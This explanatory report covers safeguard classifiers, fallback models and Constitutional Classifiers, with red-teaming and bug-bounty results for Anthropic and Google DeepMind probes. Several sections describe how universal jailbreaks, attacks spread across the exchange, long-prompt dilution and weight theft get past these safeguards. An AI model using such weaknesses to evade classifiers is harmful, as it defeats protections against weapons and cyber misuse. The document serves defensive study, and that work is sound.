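# Safeguard classifiers and fallback models: how restricting a model's deployment changes its risk

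## What safeguard classifiers and fallback models are

A safeguard classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that checks whether a request or an answer is dangerous and can block it. Developers put them around their most capable language models because the same skills that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a network or build a weapon. After a block, the developer can either refuse the request or have a less capable model answer it, which is called fallback. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both used fallback in 2026.

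Suppose a security tester asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. A classifier flags the request as offensive cybersecurity, and the system runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, instead of having Fable 5 answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the tester then sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the tester changes it back. A user who never mentions hacking might get the same notice, because the checks also cover the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads.

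Fallback is off by default for software that calls Fable 5 directly rather than through Anthropic's own apps. Unless the programmer turns it on, a blocked request returns a label for the policy area (such as "cyber" or "bio") and no usable answer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. By late 2026, six Claude models had classifiers that work this way.

### The layers a request meets

Classifiers are one of several layers of safeguards. The first layer is access rules, which determine which version of a model each person can use before they type anything. Under a trusted access programme, the developer vets users and gives those who pass a version with some safeguards removed. In OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, for example, security professionals can verify their identity to keep using a model for work that the automated checks would otherwise interrupt.

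Classifiers then check the request. For cybersecurity on Fable 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block. A system like this, in which a first check that uses little compute sends suspicious cases to one that uses more, is called a cascade. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, while some others look at only the request or only the answer.

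Developers also train the model itself to decline clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. From the outside, this kind of refusal looks much like a classifier block, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes the model's own refusals from blocks by a separate system. The separate system can also stop an answer partway through. If the application shows text as the model produces it, the user has already received the first part, and the fallback model continues from there.

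Other layers work after a request has been handled. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days. It said at launch that it does this to detect new attacks, including attacks that run across many requests, and to correct wrongful blocks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI listed "enforcement pipelines including threat intelligence" in its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model. Enforcement can mean closing an account, but it can also be milder. OpenAI at first applied some of its cyber checks to whole accounts, and account holders who lost access to the model could regain it by joining trusted access.

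Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the combination "defense in depth", meaning that each mechanism is imperfect alone, but an attacker has to get past all of them. The combination adds more protection when the mechanisms fail for different reasons. A prompt that disguises a harmful purpose as schoolwork might get past both the trained refusal and the classifier, since both respond to the apparent request. A review of a month of traffic uses other evidence, such as the same account returning to the same subject forty times.

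Of these layers, only the trained refusal is part of the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Someone who copied the weights and ran them on their own machines would keep the model's tendency to decline, but they would run it without the classifier, the weaker fallback model, logs that the developer can read or an account that the developer can close. The copy would also lack the probe, which works on the model's activations but is a separate component that the developer attaches. The trained refusal would not last long either, since whoever has the weights can train them further to remove it. Developers use a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse, to test what a model can do.

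Security against theft is therefore part of the same defence. Anthropic says that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not currently assess that such attackers are prioritising this.

### Why risk belongs to a configuration

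In this report, the underlying model is the trained weights without any outside safeguards, and a configuration is that model together with a particular set of safeguards and access rules. Claude Fable 5 is a configuration that has classifiers and is open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 is another configuration of the same weights, with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners.

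OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a model's configuration affects its responses. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5, at two access levels, to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With the default safeguards, the system either flagged the conversation or declined and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on and the documentation. A follow-up request to run the exploit against a live target failed even with trusted access, and succeeded only on GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised, authorised work. This last comparison involves different weights as well as different safeguards, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive.

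The React request is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A company's security team needs the exploit to check that a repair has worked, but a criminal can use the same file to break into companies that have not made the repair. The text of the answer is the same in both cases, so a risk assessment has to include who can obtain the answer.

A risk assessment also has to consider what attackers could do without the model. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. If a search engine or a free model offers the same instructions, a restricted model that repeats them adds little uplift, even if the instructions look alarming. A model's uplift can therefore shrink when a rival releases an equally capable model with fewer safeguards, even if the first developer changes nothing.

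Two configurations of the same weights can warrant different risk assessments, even though safeguards can fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, so it in effect gives an outsider part of the unguarded configuration. The underlying model's capability limits what someone can gain from a jailbreak or from stealing the weights, but the safeguards and access rules determine how likely anyone is to reach that limit and how many people can try. An assessment of the guarded configuration is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that its safeguards hold.

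### Base rates and the threshold

A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests is dangerous. That proportion is low because dangerous requests are rare, not because the classifier performs badly. A block still raises the chance that a request is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106.

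Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. The middle row below is the example just given. The other two rows are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern of such trade-offs.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of about 1,000,000 |
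|---|---|---|
| High (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.01%) | 8 | about 100 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 9.9 | about 10,000 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one blocks 1.5 more dangerous requests and 900 more harmless ones, or 600 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks another 0.4 dangerous requests and 9,000 harmless ones, or 22,500 for each. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm the dangerous request could do. Few developers would block 22,500 harmless requests to stop one crude phishing email, but many would do so to stop one useful step towards a pandemic. The probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks for this reason are its safety margin.

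Measured false positive rates fall on both sides of the example's 0.1%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first such system added refusals on 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 in a million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the system's successor, which refused 0.05% in real traffic, or 500 in a million. Part of the improvement comes from the cascade, because a false alarm at the first stage does not affect the user if the second stage clears it. Fable 5 launched with much broader blocks, which Anthropic said were triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can hold many requests, so that figure is not directly comparable with the other two.

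The rate of false negatives is harder to know, because missed requests aren't flagged and nobody has a full count of the dangerous requests in real traffic. Estimates have to come from tests in which people or programs deliberately attack the system, and they apply to real use only as far as real attackers resemble the testers.

Real attackers also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 64%. Attempts are not really independent, because a rewording of a failed prompt tends to fail too, but persistence still helps the attacker. Repeated attempts also give the developer more evidence about an account. In the example, a single block gives odds of about 1 to 105 that the request was dangerous. If each account sent either only dangerous requests or only harmless ones, in the same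 proportion as before, and errors were independent, a second block on the same account would move the odds to about 9 to 1 in favour of danger. Errors are not really independent either, since an honest penetration tester will trigger a cyber classifier repeatedly. This gives developers a reason to combine account review with a way for such people to prove who they are.

### Why fall back instead of refusing

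Without a fallback model, a false positive leaves the user with no answer. With one, the user still gets a reply, from a model that may be nearly as good for the purpose, so the developer can block more requests. Anthropic used this reasoning for Fable 5, saying that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal and that broad blocks with fallback allowed an earlier release. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, routing suspicious cyber traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

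A little algebra shows when the argument works. Let *q* be the probability that a request is dangerous, given its score. Let *V* be the value of the strong model's answer to a harmless user and *H* the harm if a dangerous user gets it. With refusal as the only option, blocking is worthwhile when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V*.

Now let the weaker model answer instead. The harmless user keeps a value *v*, and the dangerous user gets help that does harm *h*. Blocking is worthwhile when

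*q*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *q*)(*V* − *v*).

If *V* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, a developer that refuses blocked requests should block once the odds of danger pass 1 to 1,000. If it instead falls back to a weaker model that preserves nine tenths of the value (*v* = 0.9) and a tenth of the harm (*h* = 100), the threshold drops to 1 to 9,000, so the developer should block a far wider range of requests. But if the weaker model is almost as useful to an attacker (*h* = 950), the threshold rises to 1 to 500, and the case for blocking is weaker than with refusal. In general, fallback justifies broader blocking than refusal only when the weaker model keeps a larger share of the value than of the harm.

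Whether that condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between fields. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says more cautiously that the fallback model (by then Claude Opus 5) "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user", so it might still provide some. Opus also has its own safeguards, which would be unnecessary if its answers were harmless. A refusal gives an attacker nothing, so it remains the safer response to any one dangerous request. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, and lets the refusal stand.

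Fallbacks also still inconvenience honest users, some much more than others. Most people who use Fable 5 never see a fallback, but a virologist or a drug designer sees them so often that Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research. For that user *v* may be small, because they chose the model for its frontier capability. A false positive can also affect later requests. In Anthropic's apps, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model by default, and switching back to Fable 5 may trigger the same block again while the flagged message remains in the conversation.

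## How the classifiers were built and tested, 2023 to January 2026

### Moderation filters and Llama Guard

In 2023, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot's conversations could start with tools built to moderate online content, such as the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service or Microsoft's Azure service. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave four reasons why these tools suited chatbots badly. They did not distinguish what a user asks from what the model answers, although users mostly seek information and models mostly provide it. Each tool applied one fixed policy. Developers could access the tools only over the internet, so they could not retrain them for a particular use. The tools also used small models that were less capable than the best language models of the time.

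Meta released Llama Guard, itself a language model, in December 2023. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 2 model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. A developer gives Llama Guard a conversation and a policy written in plain language, and it returns "safe" or "unsafe" and any categories that the text violates. The same model checks both prompts and responses, with a different instruction for each.

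Llama Guard was a broad filter. Its weapons category covered guns, explosives, and biological and chemical agents, but contained only 166 of the prompts. On two public collections of labelled messages, it matched or beat the existing tools. Because those messages were fixed, the tests could not measure whether the filter would hold up against someone who rewords a blocked request until it gets through.

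Training the model to refuse did not solve this problem either. In early 2025 Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's own training blocked only 14% of them. The 86% that got through overstates how often a typical attack works, because Anthropic had first removed every prompt that failed even against a helpful-only model (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Still, an attacker who chose prompts well could expect most of them to succeed.

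### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, designed their classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions and so effectively remove a model's safeguards. They did not aim to block every harmful answer. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many different questions and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore of little use to the novice.

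The method starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about what content is allowed and what is not. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Without the rules about allowed content, the classifiers block too many harmless requests.

Language models then turn the rules into training examples. A helpful-only model writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks and add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate a new training set.

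The examples train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier checks the whole request before the guarded model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Stopping midway makes the output classifier harder to train. The system cannot take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far, not the latest one. But if training used only the highest estimate, each example would correct the classifier at a single token, which makes training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted gradually from one to the other. During training, the estimate after token *t* is

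*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) σ(*z*ₜ) + ω · max σ(*z*ᵤ), taken over all tokens *u* up to *t*.

Here *z*ₜ is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, and σ is the function that converts any number to a probability. The weight ω starts at 0, so every token contributes at first, and rises to 1 three quarters of the way through training.

### How the first generation performed

Anthropic first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and counted 183 as active. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that this may be too high because they calibrated it on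 self-reported hours.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the helpful-only model's detail in full, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all of their reports combined. Four reports passed on the hardest question, and more than 30 passed on the easiest.

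One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so a test of it alone would have missed the problem.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was far too much for a commercial product. Resisting attacks is much easier for a classifier that blocks nearly half of all traffic than for one that has to let ordinary chemistry questions through. The 4,720 hours of testing therefore show that a classifier could resist determined attackers, but not that it could do so with a refusal rate that users would accept.

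Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a random tenth of the programme's prompts. A helpful-only model gave passing answers to about 16% of them, and a model trained to refuse did so for about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even the helpful-only model's rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the classifiers, so an unguarded model's answers often contained nothing harmful.

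To estimate what this meant for a real attacker, Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons process as a series of steps. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, in line with the best participant's six out of ten. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that success at each step is independent, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak, since whatever works on the first step will probably work on the rest. Sharma and colleagues called the model illustrative.

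The version meant for actual use had smaller classifiers, more rules about allowed content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

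Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week in February 2025 and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got past all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

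The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them after seeing the first successes. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week for modest prizes, and a real attacker could have kept using it until somebody noticed.

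### Judging the whole exchange

In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring safeguards of this kind before releasing its most capable models, so their weaknesses and costs now mattered in daily use. In further testing, two classes of attack got past the separate input and output classifiers. In both, the harm was clear only when the question and answer were read together. An output classifier that receives only the answer cannot recognise a meaning that depends on the question, and an input classifier has to decide before it has an answer to check.

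These attacks also made the model perform worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This drop gives some protection, because a would-be weapon maker gains little from a wrong answer. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that the gap between the two attacks suggests other attacks might reduce the model's performance less.

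The solution was an exchange classifier. It first checked the request alone, as the input classifier did, and then checked the answer in batches of tokens as the model produced it, each time together with the conversation so far. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier already worked well when it was given the answer too. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model now checked every answer.

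Anthropic ran another bounty programme to compare the designs. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight target questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and finding one of these took 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and finding it took 100 hours.

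### What a cascade costs

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so a cascade costs much less than running a large classifier on everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gave a simple formula for the average cost per request:

cost = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *f* the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates. Dangerous requests are too rare to affect the total.

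In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage was a language model that was about a third the size of the second stage, used about a third as much compute, and escalated about 10% of traffic. In the later version, the first stage was a probe that used almost no compute and escalated about 5.5%. If running the second stage on a request takes 100 units of compute, the first cascade uses an average of about 43 units per request and the later one about 5.5.

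| Design | First stage | Escalated | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier checks everything | none | 100% | 100 |
| Small classifier first | 33 | 10% | 33 + 0.10 × 100 = 43 |
| Probe first | about 0 | 5.5% | 0 + 0.055 × 100 = 5.5 |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe cuts compute from 43 units to 5.5, a factor of nearly 8, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Under the formula, reducing escalations also saves a larger share of compute when the first stage is a probe. Halving the escalation rate would then nearly halve the total, because almost all of the compute goes to escalations. With a small classifier, the first stage uses 77% of the compute, so halving the escalation rate saves only 5 of the 43 units.

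But if an attacker gets a request past the low-compute first stage, the stronger classifier never checks it. Anthropic therefore gives the first stage of its cascades a low threshold for flagging requests. In the earlier version, it set the threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from past red-teaming.

Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the first cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone, and none of them worked on all eight questions. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

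### The linear probe

A probe adds very little computation because it uses internal activations that the guarded model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

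The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of the model's activations at token *t*, from all layers. *W* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant, both learned during training. The probe is called linear because the score inside the brackets is a weighted sum.

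Good training labels are harder to get. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to nerve agents and the other to fertiliser. In ordinary training, the "harmful" label on the first would push the paragraph's score up, and the "harmless" label on the second would push it down. The probe would settle on 50%, although the paragraph is harmless in both.

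*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two changes that deal with this. The first is to average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. The second is to weight each token's contribution to the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by how harmful the probe currently rates it. With *s*ₜ for the averaged score at token *t*, *y* for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and ℓ for the usual penalty on a wrong probability, the loss for one exchange is

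*L* = Σₜ *a*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*s*ₜ)), where *a*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*s*ᵤ/τ).

The weights *a*ₜ add up to 1, and the constant τ sets how strongly they favour the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has two positions, an innocent opening with a score of −4 and a later passage with a score of 2. The later passage gets a weight of 0.9975 and the opening 0.0025. If the label is "harmful", the opening barely counts, so the probe can go on rating it as harmless. If the label is "harmless", nearly the whole penalty falls on the later passage, where the probe was confidently wrong. The penalty belongs there because, during deployment, a single confident false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

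The researchers compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set every threshold to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer. It also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers, which is one reason not to let it block anything on its own.

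### The production system

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the separate classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On the attacks in the test set, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. A probe combined with one classifier also stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined, even though the second pair used more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for that comparison using the test data, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations. Fable 5's cyber classifiers later used the same basic arrangement.

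The table gives the results for the four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first row is the researchers' rebuilt version of the earlier input and output classifiers, not the 2025 original.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
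| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold cost reduction in the paper's abstract is measured from the most expensive design, a drop from 150 to 3.5. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction comes from newer models and better engineering rather than from the cascade or the probe. Switching to the newer second-stage classifier alone cut costs threefold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

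The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. The cascade without a probe had a slightly lower rate, 0.036%, so adding the probe reduced the cost but not the refusals. An abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2026, gives the figures for the cascade without a probe, which are a 5.4-fold cost reduction and a refusal rate of 0.036%. The version in the conference proceedings gives the 40-fold reduction and 0.05%.

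Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The paper's main robustness claim is that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. "Comparable" means at least half of the unguarded model's score on the grading list. This makes the claim stronger than it sounds in one respect, because an attack that got only half the detail on every question would have refuted it.

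In other respects, the claim is narrower than it sounds. After 30 hours of work, one attack got through on more than five of the eight questions, and an attacker with six or seven answers might be able to find the rest elsewhere. The claim also covers only single attacks. Someone could collect all eight answers by using one jailbreak for some questions and a second for the others, and neither would count as universal.

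The sample is also small for an event this rare. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, with about a one in three chance of producing none. Finding none is weak evidence that universal jailbreaks had become rarer. Anthropic had also changed the conditions by the second test, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants sample questions with the grading lists. Finding no universal jailbreaks despite the higher reward and extra information would count in the system's favour, but the new questions make the two rates harder to compare.

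The result is also weak evidence about the most skilled attackers. The experts who broke the cascade that had no probe worked outside the bounty programme, so the programme's record of no universal jailbreaks did not show what they could do. All eight questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, a subject on which few ordinary users need detailed answers. Hacking requests are harder to classify, because security professionals send requests like an attacker's every day.

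### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind worked on that harder task at the same time. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked only the user's input, not the model's response.

Long prompts were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, which works for a short question. But if a user hides a 100-token harmful request in 900,000 tokens of code, the request makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the average. In the tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

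Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so the harmless code around a request no longer dilutes its score. But taking a maximum gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that used the highest single-token scores caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

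The table compares an averaging probe, the chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
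| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New attacks written by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Short prompts on other subjects | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short prompts about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The chosen probe matched or beat Flash on several kinds of attack, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 42% of the new attacks and flagged 1 in 15 harmless questions about security. Both figures are much worse than Anthropic's, partly because many security requests are dual use, although the test sets differ too much for a direct comparison.

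Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind combined its probe with a language model, but it used two thresholds. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and runs the language model only for scores in between. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe can clear an exchange on its own, but blocking one requires a second check. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The best settings depend on how much each kind of error matters, and Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They cautioned that most of their cascade results were within each other's margins of error.

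Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini products. However, Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Their test attacks were fixed in advance. Cunningham and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own early probes. They suggested that a probe might be easier to attack than a separate classifier because it is part of the model the attacker is already manipulating. Anthropic now argues instead that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. Its 1,736 hours of red-teaming are some evidence for this, but a second classifier always backed up the probe in those tests.

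## Safeguards become a condition of release, May 2025 to May 2026

### Arguing from safeguards instead of inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest one for an AI model is that the model isn't capable of helping with serious harm, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case. Once a model might be capable enough, its developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. An inability argument is about the underlying model, so it still holds if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights, but an argument from safeguards applies to only one configuration and holds only while the safeguards work.

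In May 2025, Anthropic used safeguards to justify releasing Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules, ties protections to capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic explained that a model also needs these protections if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below the threshold.

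Opus 4 was such a model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not settled whether the model needed ASL-3, because it takes longer to get a clear answer from tests as models get closer to a threshold. It applied the protections as a precaution and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

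The policy required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. A footnote adds that this may be impossible to show for a model whose weights are public. A developer can therefore make this case only while it controls access to the model.

Anthropic wrote the conditions and judged whether it had met them. On 14 May 2025, the same month as the release, it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

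### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons and, like the earlier ones, were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic was not trying to hide facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimated that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

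Constitutional Classifiers blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened. Slower, more powerful classifiers searched past traffic for jailbreaks that had not been blocked. Anthropic also paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers, and Anthropic vetted applicants by hand.

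Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers whenever it learned of a new jailbreak, usually within 1 to 10 days. To test this approach, it split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took under an hour and testing it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Both halves came from the same red-teaming programme, so the test mostly shows that retraining works against variations on known methods. Anthropic expected some future attacks to need a different kind of defence, which could take weeks or months to build.

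The evidence on how well the classifiers resisted attack came mostly from earlier versions. The four people who completed all eight questions in the public challenge of February 2025 needed at least 33 hours, and about 50 on average. But the classifiers in that challenge were larger than the ones on Opus 4 and could block more harmless requests. In automated tests, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the system the attackers had faced. These tests replay old attacks and do not cover adaptive ones.

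Anthropic also argued that even a successful jailbreak makes the model less useful. In the public challenge, the answers that passed contained on average about 70% as many of the graded details as a helpful-only model's answers. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they might have got more details by continuing. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only model's.

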